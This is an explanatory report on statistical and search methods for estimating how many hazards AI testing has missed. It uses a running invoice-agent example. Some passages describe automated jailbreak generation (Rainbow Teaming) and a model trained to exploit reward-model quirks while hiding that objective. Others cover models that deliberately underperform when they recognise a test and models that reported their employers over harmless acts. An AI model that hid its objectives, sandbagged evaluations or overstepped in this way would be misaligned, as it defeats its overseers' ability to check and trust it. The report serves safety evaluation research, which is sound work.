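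Evidence from AI systems is thinner. An early case in the 2004 paper is a program that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. Tests of all pairs of input values found over 80% of two kinds of bugs in the planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interface.

More recent research has mostly addressed other questions. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) treats the dimensions of a model's inputs and outputs as the factors to combine. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites a finding that data covering more combinations produced a better model. This supports using varied data, but it is little evidence of how many conditions must combine to cause a failure.

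*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) reports an average of 1.8 faults per bug in five collections of bugs, with a maximum of 13. This average counts the faults in the program, not the conditions that triggered the failure, so it is not comparable to the figures in the table above. According to *TestifAI* (2026), combinatorial testing assumes that most failures need only a few factors. The paper adds that earlier uses of the method on deep learning aimed for varied tests and did not try to predict how factors combine to affect a model.

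### Covering an operating domain

Aviation regulators ask for more than pairs. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, expects the makers of an AI-based system to show that their tests cover all the conditions in its operational design domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way to do this in five steps:

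1. Merge closely related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain or snow.
2. Work out which of the remaining parameters depend on one another, and whether the dependence follows from physical laws or only from statistics.
3. Use these dependencies to remove combinations that are impossible or do not matter for safety.
4. Divide the range of each parameter into intervals, or "bins", with finer bins where small differences matter more.
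5. Check which of the remaining combinations of bins the tests have reached.

Coverage is the fraction of relevant combinations that at least one test has reached. The domain counts as complete only when coverage equals 1. Otherwise, the engineers get a list of the missing combinations and can write a test for each one.

The researchers at the German Aerospace Center tried this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes near. Its five variables are the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous advice. Merging was unnecessary with so few variables, but the number of combinations still fell sharply:

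| Stage | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All five variables: 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 | 55,296,000 |
| With the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice each held at one value | 192,000 |
| After removing encounters considered unable to lead to a near collision | 76,416 |
| Relevant combinations reached by existing data | 2,001 |

The researchers removed some encounters by calculating how far an aircraft could climb or descend before the two were closest. At the maximum rate of 3,200 feet a minute, it can climb or descend about 533 feet in 10 seconds. A near collision means a vertical gap of 100 feet or less, so if the two will be closest in 10 seconds, it cannot nearly collide with an aircraft flying level more than 633 feet above or below it. The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically.

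The 1.97 million existing records from earlier work covered only 2.62% of the relevant combinations. Nobody had collected them with coverage in mind, but the result still shows that a very large number of tests can leave most of a domain unexplored.

Stefani and colleagues write that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. Whether that is true depends on what the system might do wrong. If one aircraft is below another and descending, the two are moving apart, but a faulty system could tell the lower pilot to climb. A coverage check that excludes such encounters would not require testing for this error. By far the largest reduction came from fixing two variables, so full coverage of the remaining combinations would apply only to encounters in which the other aircraft flies level, and would not account for any effect of the previous advice.

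The invoice company could make a similar mistake with its wages. With 60,000 euros in the account and 45,000 euros due in wages, no single bill of 15,000 euros or less can prevent the wage payment, so assessors might remove all such bills from the tests. The tests would then miss the payday example, in which two bills of exactly 15,000 euros together left too little to pay the wages.

Where a dependence is only statistical, engineers may filter out very unlikely combinations if the regulator agrees. This is riskier for the invoice agent, because a fraudster can deliberately create an unlikely combination. The method also doesn't yet handle categories with no natural order, so the company could use it for amounts and dates, but probably not for types of document.

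### Gaps in a complete table

The choice of levels can hide a hazard. "Under 5,000 euros" includes bills for 50 euros and for 4,999 euros, and testing one may reveal nothing about the other. An agent might handle "48.00" correctly and still read "48,00" as 4,800. If the company used six levels per characteristic instead of three, the minimum number of rows needed to cover the pairs would rise from 9 to 36.

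Testing each row once would also miss most rare behaviour. If the agent pays 1 forged invoice in 100 under the settings in row 6, a single test with a forged invoice has a 1% chance of revealing the problem. With 300 independent tests, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. At 300 tests per row, nine rows would require 2,700 tests, and an array of 151 rows would require 45,300. Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered after one test, but they make clear that this shows only that someone tried the combination, not that the system behaves correctly under it.

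Testers also need to recognise a wrong result. Kuhn and colleagues point out that 1,000 tests are of little help if nobody can determine what the system should have done in each. Testers can easily judge how the system handles a forged invoice because they forged it themselves. A payment that matches its invoice but leaves too little for the wages is harder to judge, and a tester who only compares payments with invoices would pass it.

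The order of events can also matter, as it does with the December invoices. A row that specifies only the type of document cannot represent that order. Kuhn and colleagues warned in their 2004 paper that combinatorial testing may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events. NIST offers a separate tool that builds arrays of sequences, which the company could use to test different orders of invoices, corrections and reminders.

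A covering array also has the same weakness as the morphological box, because no row can include a characteristic that nobody listed. The nine-row table leaves out the time of year. Once somebody notices this omission, correcting it would take little extra work. Adding three times of year would raise the number of configurations from 81 to 243 and the number of pairs from 54 to 90, but 11 rows would be enough to cover every pair.

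## Estimating how many hazards were missed

A table that covers every pair of levels shows which combinations the company has tried, but not how many hazards remain undiscovered. The hazards already found give some indication of that number. Few may be left if two teams keep finding the same ones, but there are probably many more if every tenth test reveals a new one. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate how many species live in a forest they have only partly surveyed, and their formulas also work for hazards, within limits.

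### Comparing two teams' lists

Capture-recapture is a way of estimating the size of an animal population. Biologists catch, tag and release some animals, and later make a second catch. If half of the animals in the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

For hazards, one team's list supplies the tags and the other team's list is the second catch. Suppose that team A finds 40 hazards in the invoice agent, team B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Team A found 20 of team B's 30 hazards, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the hazards, the total is

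N = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about 10 remain.

With numbers this small, chance affects the estimate a good deal. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which uses the method to count cases, gives a version of the formula corrected for small samples, along with a confidence interval. For the two teams, it gives (41 × 31 / 21) − 1 = 59.5 hazards, with a 95% interval from about 49 to 70. The teams have already found 50, so from 0 to about 20 could be missing, even if every assumption behind the method holds.

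Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, tried the method on a real project. Two contractors were competing to supply the British Ministry of Defence with equipment for a mobile land platform, and each kept its own hazard log. A safety auditor matched the two logs halfway through the assessment phase. A different auditor, who had not seen the earlier result, matched them again at the end.

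| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | On both logs | Different hazards found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 83.6 |
| Midpoint, without features later abandoned | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

Based on the final figures, the contractors together had missed about one hazard. Caseley and colleagues found this encouraging and thought the search might have matured. They also warn that the estimate goes wrong if some hazards are easier to find than others. Both contractors used HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects, so they may have found the same easy hazards and missed the same difficult ones.

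This error can be large. Suppose the invoice agent has 60 hazards, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of the 30 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 30 hard ones. On average, each team finds 27 + 3 = 30 hazards, and 30 × 0.9² + 30 × 0.1² = 24.6 are on both lists, so together the teams find 30 + 30 − 24.6 = 35.4. The formula gives an estimated total of 30 × 30 / 24.6 = 36.6. The teams would conclude that they missed about one hazard, when they missed almost 25.

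The two teams in that example work independently. If they shared a checklist or an incomplete description of the system, the estimate would probably be even lower. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes a similar problem in Norwegian records of deaths at work. When the police and the labour inspectorate know about a death, the doctor who examines the body has probably heard from them and so also reports it as work-related. The registers therefore overlap more than independent ones would, which makes the estimated total too small.

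Dependence can also make the estimated total too large. If the company tells team B to avoid the areas team A has covered, the lists might share only 5 hazards, and the formula would give 40 × 30 / 5 = 240.

Two lists cannot show whether the teams were independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends at least three sources, although it found only one study that used three. Even three teams will all miss the December problem if none of them knows about provisional invoices, and their lists will look just as complete. Software inspectors have also used capture-recapture, and *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* notes that it tends to produce extreme overestimates and underestimates.

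### Counting the types that appear once

A company with only one team can look at how often each type of problem turns up. Suppose testers give an early version of the agent 200 scenarios, drawn at random from the work it will do. They record every problem, including minor ones such as a missing reference number, and no scenario produces more than one problem. They see 50 types of problem, of which 12 appear exactly once and 6 exactly twice.

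The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next scenario will show a new type is the number of types seen once, f₁, divided by the number of scenarios, n:

f₁ / n = 12 / 200 = 6%

This is because any of the 200 scenarios could have come last. The last one would have shown a new type only if no other scenario in the sample had the same type of problem, and that is true of 12 of the 200.

Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. A missing mass of 6% could consist of 6 unseen types of hazard that each occur in 1% of scenarios, or of 600 that each occur in 0.01%, so it does not determine how many hazards were missed. For a company about to release an agent, the chance of meeting a new problem may matter more than the number of problems. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) makes this point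 about ordinary software, where ten faults in an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

They describe f₁/n as an upper bound, but the bound holds only on average. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common faults and 25 user reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was below the true value in 47% of the simulated samples. With 100 reports, it was below in only 11%.

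A guarantee for a single sample is much looser. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses a related estimate to study models' errors about arbitrary facts, quotes a guarantee that holds for any mixture of common and rare types. For n scenarios, the estimate has at least a 95% probability of being within 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n) of the true missing mass. This margin is 36 percentage points for 200 scenarios, so the company could rule out only a missing mass above 42%. For 20,000 scenarios it is 3.6 points. Typical errors are smaller than these worst cases.

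Chao's estimator gives a number of types. It adds to the S types already seen an estimate of the unseen ones, based on f₁ and on f₂, the number of types seen twice:

S + f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 50 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 62

The formula follows from a model in which each of K types turns up at random, λ times on average. The expected numbers of types seen zero, one and two times are then Ke^−λ, Kλe^−λ and Kλ²e^−λ/2. Squaring the second and dividing by twice the third gives the first, which is the expected number of unseen types. If some types are rarer than others, as is nearly always the case, the true number of unseen types is on average at least this large. The company's estimate is therefore that it missed at least about 62 types.

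In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) collect short prompt instructions that improve a language model's work on a task, then use the estimator to gauge how many useful instructions they have not yet found. In practice they use a corrected version, S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)), which also works when no type appears twice. For the invoice agent it gives 59.4.

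Assessors could do the same with hazards that a language model suggests, but the draws would not be fully independent. Spangher and colleagues mention the same problem with their sources, which supply instructions in batches. A model that lists 20 hazards will usually avoid repeating itself, so more types appear only once and the estimated total is too large.

### A hazard that never appeared

Sometimes testers look for one particular hazard and never see it. Suppose the agent refuses all of 200 forged invoices. If it pays a forgery with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of 200 refusals is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 1.49%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, a good approximation for any large number of trials is

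upper bound on p = 3 / n = 3 / 200 = 1.5%

By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident that the agent pays fewer than 1.5% of such forgeries. If the company receives 5 a year, it should expect to pay at most one about every 13 years.

The bound is too low if the trials are not independent. Two hundred copies of one forgery with different amounts give little more evidence than a single trial. The bound also applies only to forgeries like those in the test.

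For very rare harms, a clean result means little. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a benchmark of 520 trials and compares two hypotheses, one with half the harm rate of the other. If those rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, a clean result is only about 1.03 times as likely under the lower rate, so it should barely change anyone's opinion about which is right.

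### Software tests as a survey of species

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought many of these estimators into software testing. He studied fuzzers, which are programs that test other software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. He treated each input as an animal and each route an input can take through the code as a species. An input that crashes the program also counts as a new species, even if its route is familiar.

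One of his examples is a week-long run of a fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many web browsers use to read images. The estimated totals for the first two columns below come from applying Chao's formula to his counts.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million | 973 million |
| Routes found | 4,944 | about 5,100 | 5,392 |
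| Routes seen once | 447 | 95 | not reported |
| Routes seen twice | 70 | 42 | not reported |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new route | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million | not reported |
| Estimated total number of routes | 6,371 | about 5,200 | 5,408 |

The fuzzer found no crashes. A tester who knew only that might have judged progress by the time since the last new route, which fell from 18 minutes at the half-day mark to 31 seconds after a full day. By that measure, the search seemed to be getting further from its end, although the chance of finding a new route had dropped by almost 90%. That chance is also an upper estimate of the chance that the next input causes a new crash, because every new crash would count as a new route.

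The estimated totals were less steady. The estimate after 12 hours was almost 1,000 routes higher than the estimate after a week, and the estimate after 24 hours was lower than the number of routes the fuzzer eventually found. This may be partly because AFL does not draw inputs independently, but makes new inputs by altering earlier ones that proved interesting. Böhme tested the estimators on six programs, with over eight months of fuzzing in total, and found that the errors shrank as the number of inputs grew.

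### When two findings count as one

A fuzzer can tell automatically whether two inputs took the same route through a program, but people have to decide whether two hazards are the same. Suppose one of the 12 types of hazard seen only once in the invoice agent is reading "48,00" as 4,800, and another is reading "1.200" as 1.2. If the testers merge them into "misreads the separators in numbers", they have 49 types, of which 10 appear once and 7 twice. The estimated chance of a new type falls from 6% to 5%, and Chao's estimate of the total number of types falls from 62 to 49 + 10² / (2 × 7) = 56.

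Capture-recapture has the same weakness. One of the defence contractors listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate manuals as separate hazards, while the other wrote only "human error". For the two workshops at the London clinic that Potts and colleagues studied, the formula gives an estimate of more than 250 hazards if only full matches count, and about 150 if partial matches count too.

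Dividing hazards into finer types generally makes a search for them look less complete. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect with data from wearable motion sensors. The paper splits 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity, first into 44 situations and then into 78. At each step, a larger share of the expected use fell into situations with too few examples. With a still finer division, about 95% of the expected use was in situations with fewer than five examples.

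Duplicates with different wording also distort the estimate. Spangher and colleagues point out that if they fail to merge paraphrases, they count too many items as seen only once. Assessors would have the same problem if they recorded "pays a fake bill" and "accepts a forged invoice" as two types of hazard.

No way of dividing failures into types is correct for every purpose. A useful rule in practice is to count a failure as new if the developer's existing safeguards would not deal with it, as Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Under this rule, the two misread numbers are one type if a single fix to the number reader prevents both. The company should choose a rule before it sees the results, because a team under pressure to finish could otherwise lower the estimate by merging a few entries.

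### Checking the estimate again and again

If a team recalculates the estimate after every batch of tests and stops as soon as it looks low, it will sometimes stop only because luck has pushed the estimate below the truth. A bound that holds 95% of the time for a sample of fixed size can fail much more often when a team works this way. Li and colleagues derive a bound on the missing mass that remains valid however often developers check it and whenever they stop.

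The reasoning uses an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of a new type of failure is below some value, such as 5%. In a simplified version, the gambler starts with 1 euro. Each scenario without a new failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and each new failure multiplies it by 0.05. If the chance is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. If the chance is higher, the gambler loses money on average.

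In either case, the probability that the gambler ever reaches 20 euros is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler does reach 20 euros, the developers can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a new failure has fallen below 5%. A gambler starting afresh needs 62 scenarios in a row without a new failure to get there. The full algorithm averages over bets of different sizes and over gamblers who start at different times, so the many failures discovered early in testing do not count against the system forever.

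Li and colleagues tried their method on SWE-Chat, a set of records of coding agents in real use. Their bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checks, and even tighter than an uncorrected one, which is valid only for a single check, made at a time fixed in advance. On artificial data, where they knew the true missing mass, the bound held about as often as it was supposed to. They also extend the method to tests in which a language model does some of the labelling of failures, which is cheaper but introduces mistakes.

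### When the work changes

Every estimate so far relies on the sample resembling the agent's future work. Suppose 20 of the 200 scenarios involved foreign suppliers, and 3 of these showed a hazard type that appeared only once. The other 9 scenarios with such a type were among the 180 domestic ones. The chance of a new type is then 3/20 = 15% for foreign invoices and 9/180 = 5% for domestic ones. If the company expands abroad and half of its invoices become foreign, the overall chance rises from 6% to 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 5% = 10%.

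The company can make this correction because it knows how the mix will change and has tested both kinds of invoice. Li and colleagues also extend their bound to known changes in the mix of tasks. Neither correction is possible for a kind of work missing from the sample, such as invoices in a language the agent has never processed.

Repairs change the system too. If the agent rejects every invoice in a foreign currency, nobody can find out whether it converts the amounts correctly. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare such a fault to a closed door with other faults behind it. They argue that hidden faults do not affect the estimate, because no user can reach them, but say that the estimate applies only to the software in its current state. After the company repairs the rejection fault, it needs a new sample, at least of foreign-currency invoices.

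### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Developers often test a language model on hundreds or thousands of requests before it answers billions. If a harm never appears in the tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its rate but no estimate of the rate itself. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each request by estimating the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour. A request that produces the behaviour once in 1,000 attempts is more worrying than one that does so once in a billion, although a single attempt at either would almost certainly look harmless.

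Their main method has four steps:

1. Estimate this probability, p, for every request in the sample.
2. Take the ten requests with the highest values and convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the rarer and more dangerous requests that a larger number of users would send.

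The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the most effective of 100 forged invoices has a 0.1% chance of deceiving the agent, and the most effective of 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The forecast is 3.1 for 10,000 forgeries, or a 4.6% chance, and 2.0 for 100,000, or about a 13% chance.

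Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. Across these settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. When they used 900 requests to forecast misuse among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample.

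A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Most of these tests also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test, the team sampled full answers and looked for a revealing keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

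The method only works for behaviours that someone has already named, so it helps with rare known hazards but not unknown ones. Jones and colleagues also assume that later requests come from the same source as the sample, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt. For example, a fraudster who learns which of the 1,000 forgeries came closest to working will not choose the next one at random.

### A coverage curve for tests of AI agents

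In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) examine how much existing safety benchmarks for tool-using agents leave out. They regard the number of possible unsafe interactions as unbounded and do not claim that any set of tests is complete. Their system, SafeAudit, plots how many uncovered problems turn up as the number of tests grows.

A language model lists sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger and works out how each could go wrong. It then writes specific test cases with different users and instructions. Separately, the researchers turn the cases in an existing benchmark into a short set of safety rules. They give the agent these rules and run it on the new cases. If the agent still does something unsafe, the case counts as uncovered, because the benchmark did not lead to a rule that prevents it.

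One uncovered case resembles the invoice agent's work. A user asks an agent to answer an email about an invoice and use the payment link in that email. The agent answers the right email but takes the link from a different email, which may be malicious.

The researchers generated 500 cases for each of 12 settings, such as email, travel and finance, from three benchmarks, and ran them on three models. The share of uncovered cases ranged from 5.6% to 78%. They summarize this share as more than 20%, but 17 of the 36 results are lower. The low results are also less certain than the high ones. The model that judged whether the agent's actions were safe has a reported accuracy of 91.5%, so its mistakes could account for most of a 5.6% share.

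For two of the settings, the researchers plotted the share of uncovered cases for 10 to 100 tests. The share rose at first and then levelled off. Reporting such a curve is more honest than claiming completeness, because readers can see whether further tests were still revealing more. But the share is a proportion of the cases that SafeAudit generated, so it does not estimate how many hazards remain or how often users will encounter them. The curve might have levelled off because the model writing the tests stopped producing new kinds of cases, even if hazards remained.

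The researchers could get closer to such an estimate with data they already have. They sorted the unsafe cases by what went wrong, at what point and in what situation. In most settings, over half of the uncovered cases were of a kind missing from the benchmark. If they also counted how many kinds appeared once and how many twice, they could apply the Good-Turing and Chao formulas. The results would describe the kinds of failure that SafeAudit is likely to generate, which may differ from those users encounter.

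### Hazards that no sample could reach

Even a perfect estimate covers only the hazards the sampling procedure could have found. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Spangher and colleagues similarly say that their figures describe what their own sources have not yet supplied and don't cover anything that no source could ever supply.

The invoice company should therefore describe the sample next to the estimate, because "a 6% chance of a new type of problem" is hard to interpret on its own. If the estimate reads "a 6% chance in scenarios drawn from invoices received between January and March", a colleague knows what to ask next, and the company can take the sample into account when deciding whether to stop.

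More tests from the same source do not reveal hazards outside it. If the testers drew another 20,000 invoices from the first three months of the year, the number of types seen only once might fall to zero, and the estimated chance of a new type would then fall to zero too. The agent could still pay both a provisional invoice and its correction in December, and no invoice in the sample could have revealed this.

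## Searching for hazards nobody has named

To find the December problem, the invoice company has to look outside its sample without knowing beforehand what to expect. Open-ended search is meant for this situation, but the searchers still have to start from something, and their starting point limits what they can find.

| Search | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for novelty | Some starting inputs and a way to score results | Software alters the inputs and keeps those with new or worse results | A varied collection of failures |
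| Blind audit | A model, and investigators who do not know what is wrong with it | The investigators question the model and may inspect its internals and training data | A claim about what the model does and why |
| Observation of real use | Records of conversations, actions and incidents | People or software group the records and look for surprises | Patterns in what has already happened |
| Scenario-writing | A description of the system, and people who can imagine its future | Writers work out how a harm could come about, and other people estimate it | Detailed stories, each with a probability and a loss |

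### Rewarding unfamiliar results

Most automated testing looks for the worst result it can get. In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who study computer programs that imitate evolution, proposed dropping the objective and rewarding any result that differs from earlier ones. A common way to score novelty is to take the average distance from a new result to the k most similar results so far:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

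Suppose the company describes each test of its agent by two numbers, the share of the bill that the agent pays and the days it takes. Three earlier tests gave (1, 2), (1, 3) and (1, 4). If the agent pays in full after three days in a new test, the novelty, which is the average distance from the three earlier results, is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. If the agent pays the same bill twice after three days, the result is (2, 3) and the novelty is 1.28. If it pays once after 12 days, the novelty is 9.

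The search would therefore put far more effort into late payments than into double payments, only because the company counted in days. Novelty is a poor guide to how much a finding matters, so somebody still has to sort the results by severity. The search would also ignore a false account number in the agent's notes, since neither of the numbers it uses describes the notes.

A related method, quality-diversity search, keeps the strongest result of each kind. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied it to requests that make language models give unsafe answers. They stored the requests in an archive, a grid with ten categories of risk along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one request. The software then repeats a loop:

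1. It picks a stored request at random and chooses another cell to improve, usually one whose present request works badly.
2. A language model rewrites the request to fit the risk category and the style of the chosen cell.
3. The software discards the new request if it is too similar to the old one.
4. The model under test answers the new request.
5. Another language model compares this answer with the answer to the request already in the cell. The request with the less safe answer keeps the place.

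After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the requests in the archive worked against two small Llama models, and 98% worked against two other small models. All four models are now old, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest. Starting from requests in other cells evidently helped, because versions of the search without this step did worse.

A full grid may still contain few distinct weaknesses. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the third step, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the similarity between requests also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical wording. The search had found a few requests that worked in almost every cell and was copying them across the grid.

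Another of their experiments shows that developers could easily overestimate a repair if they tested it only with requests found before the repair. They trained one of the Llama models to refuse the requests from 12 archives, then tried 300 requests from three other archives. The success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the repaired model, 39% of the requests in the resulting archive worked.

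### Searching without a grid

Samvelyan and colleagues call their method open-ended, but they acknowledge that people choose the features and categories in advance and that these stay fixed. In practice, the search is open-ended only within each cell, or combination of categories. If the invoice company built a grid from types of document and types of trick, the software might generate forgeries that no fraudster has tried. But the grid would have no cell for an honest supplier who sends two honest invoices, because that case involves no trick.

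Most successors to Rainbow Teaming kept its grid. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes two from 2024. Ferret added a way of ranking candidate requests, and Ruby Teaming added a memory of earlier ones. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) trains attacking models to produce particular kinds of attack. It takes its risk categories from an existing safety filter and its attack styles from an enlarged version of Rainbow Teaming's list.

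Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, form groups from the requests themselves. Their software puts similar requests in the same "species" and uses the species to select which requests to alter or combine next. They tried two measures of similarity. One compares the general meaning of two texts, and the other estimates whether each text implies the other. They tested each measure with two ways of forming groups, running every combination ten times with 2,000 requests per run.

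The groups depended heavily on these choices. Comparing the general meaning of 3,139 requests produced species that mostly kept to one topic. With the other measure, one of the grouping methods produced a few very large species that mixed topics. During the searches, the most successful requests became less varied in meaning under every combination, and more species did not reliably prevent this. Readers therefore can't learn much from a report that a search "found 40 kinds of failure" unless they know how the software separated one kind from another.

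The category of harm also stays fixed without the grid. Shelar and Desell choose one category in advance and score each answer for it with moderation software. Their search can find new ways to cause that harm, but a harm that the moderation software does not recognise scores nothing. Nobody can measure how much of the hazard space these searches cover, because the total number of kinds of failure is unknown. The estimators of undiscovered types are less reliable here, as they are for fuzzers, because the search software builds on its earlier successes.

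### Auditing a model with a planted secret

In a blind audit, investigators look for a model's faults without being told what they are. Having someone else plant a fault beforehand makes it possible to check whether the audit works. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

Researchers first trained a model on documents about supposed quirks of reward models, the software that scores a language model's answers during training. One such quirk was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the quirks and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited other quirks described in the documents, even though this later training had never rewarded it for them. It had apparently learned the general objective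 of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

Four teams had three days to investigate a model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model requests and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

Because only one team lacked access, the result cannot show how much of the difference came from access and how much from the team. Still, we can reasonably expect an auditor with less access to find less. The training data also contained documents about the quirks that the model exploited, which gave the teams with access something to search for. If an objective arose by accident, the training data might contain no such documents.

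AI agents can now do some of this work. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic reported that a single agent found the same model's objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many investigations raised the rate to 42%. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) widened the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Some tools that exposed hidden behaviours well on their own did not help an agent that had to decide when to use them and how to interpret their output.

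Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, tests models that have no deliberately planted flaws. A researcher writes a short instruction about what to explore. An auditing model then plays the users, makes up the results of any tools, and tries different approaches, while another model scores the conversations. Petri found that some models tried to report their employers for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets, a hazard few people would have thought to list. But without planted flaws to find, researchers can't calculate a success rate, and an audit that finds nothing may have missed many hazards.

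### When a model behaves differently under test

An audit also relies on the model behaving the same under investigation as it does elsewhere. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, warn that a model with harmful aims might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Developers can set up situations in which a model appears able to cause harm unobserved, and see whether it does. Harmful behaviour in such a test is evidence of a problem, but good behaviour is only weak evidence of safety, since a capable model might recognise the test.

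One proposed remedy is to train a model on examples of a task so that it shows its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work for known kinds of software flaw. It cannot work for a kind of attack that nobody has discovered, because there are no examples to train on. This makes the remedy least useful for the hazards that open-ended search is supposed to find.

A model can also behave differently under test without any harmful aim. Suppose the invoice company tests its agent only with invented suppliers, which have no payment history. The agent may treat their bills more cautiously than a bill from a supplier it has paid for years, and the testers would then underestimate how easily a fraudster could imitate such a supplier.

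Investigators may also miss a hazard because their tools are poor. Barnett and Thiergart describe a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of one class of flaws. Other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt. An audit before that improvement could have concluded in good faith that the ability was minor.

### Watching what people and agents do

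Developers can look for hazards in real use instead of in artificial tests. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study conversations without having staff read them. A language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a language model names the groups and leaves out private details. Analysts can then browse the groups for uses they did not expect. One group led Anthropic to a network of accounts producing spam for search engines.

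To protect privacy, the system sensibly drops groups that contain too few users, but this also removes hazards that have happened only once or twice. The invoice company has no such reason to drop small groups of its own payments. If it grouped a year of payments by the agent's stated reasons, it might find a group of two called "corrected invoices", both from December, but somebody would still have to look at them and question them.

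Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, so they can monitor that use too. Software can check the agents' actions and pass unusual ones to a person. Even this is late for some hazards, because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, training a powerful model with harmful aims or using it inside the company could lead to a loss of control. Monitoring that begins at release would miss both stages.

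Once harm has occurred, incident reports can show what earlier searches missed. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 publicly reported incidents in which generative AI was at fault, drawn from two databases whose entries people submit and review. For each incident, two researchers recorded who suffered, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. They started with categories from earlier taxonomies and changed them when an incident did not fit.

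Only one of the 41 harms in the final taxonomy was missing from the literature the team had reviewed. In this harm, AI-generated material floods places meant for human work. Several magazines, for example, received so many poor AI-written stories that they closed their online submissions. The researchers assigned this harm to 26 incidents.

One new harm out of 41 could mean that existing lists of broad harms are nearly complete, or that people who start with a list tend to fit what they see into it. Both are probably partly true. About a dozen of the harms appeared only once, which suggests that a larger collection of incidents would contain more types.

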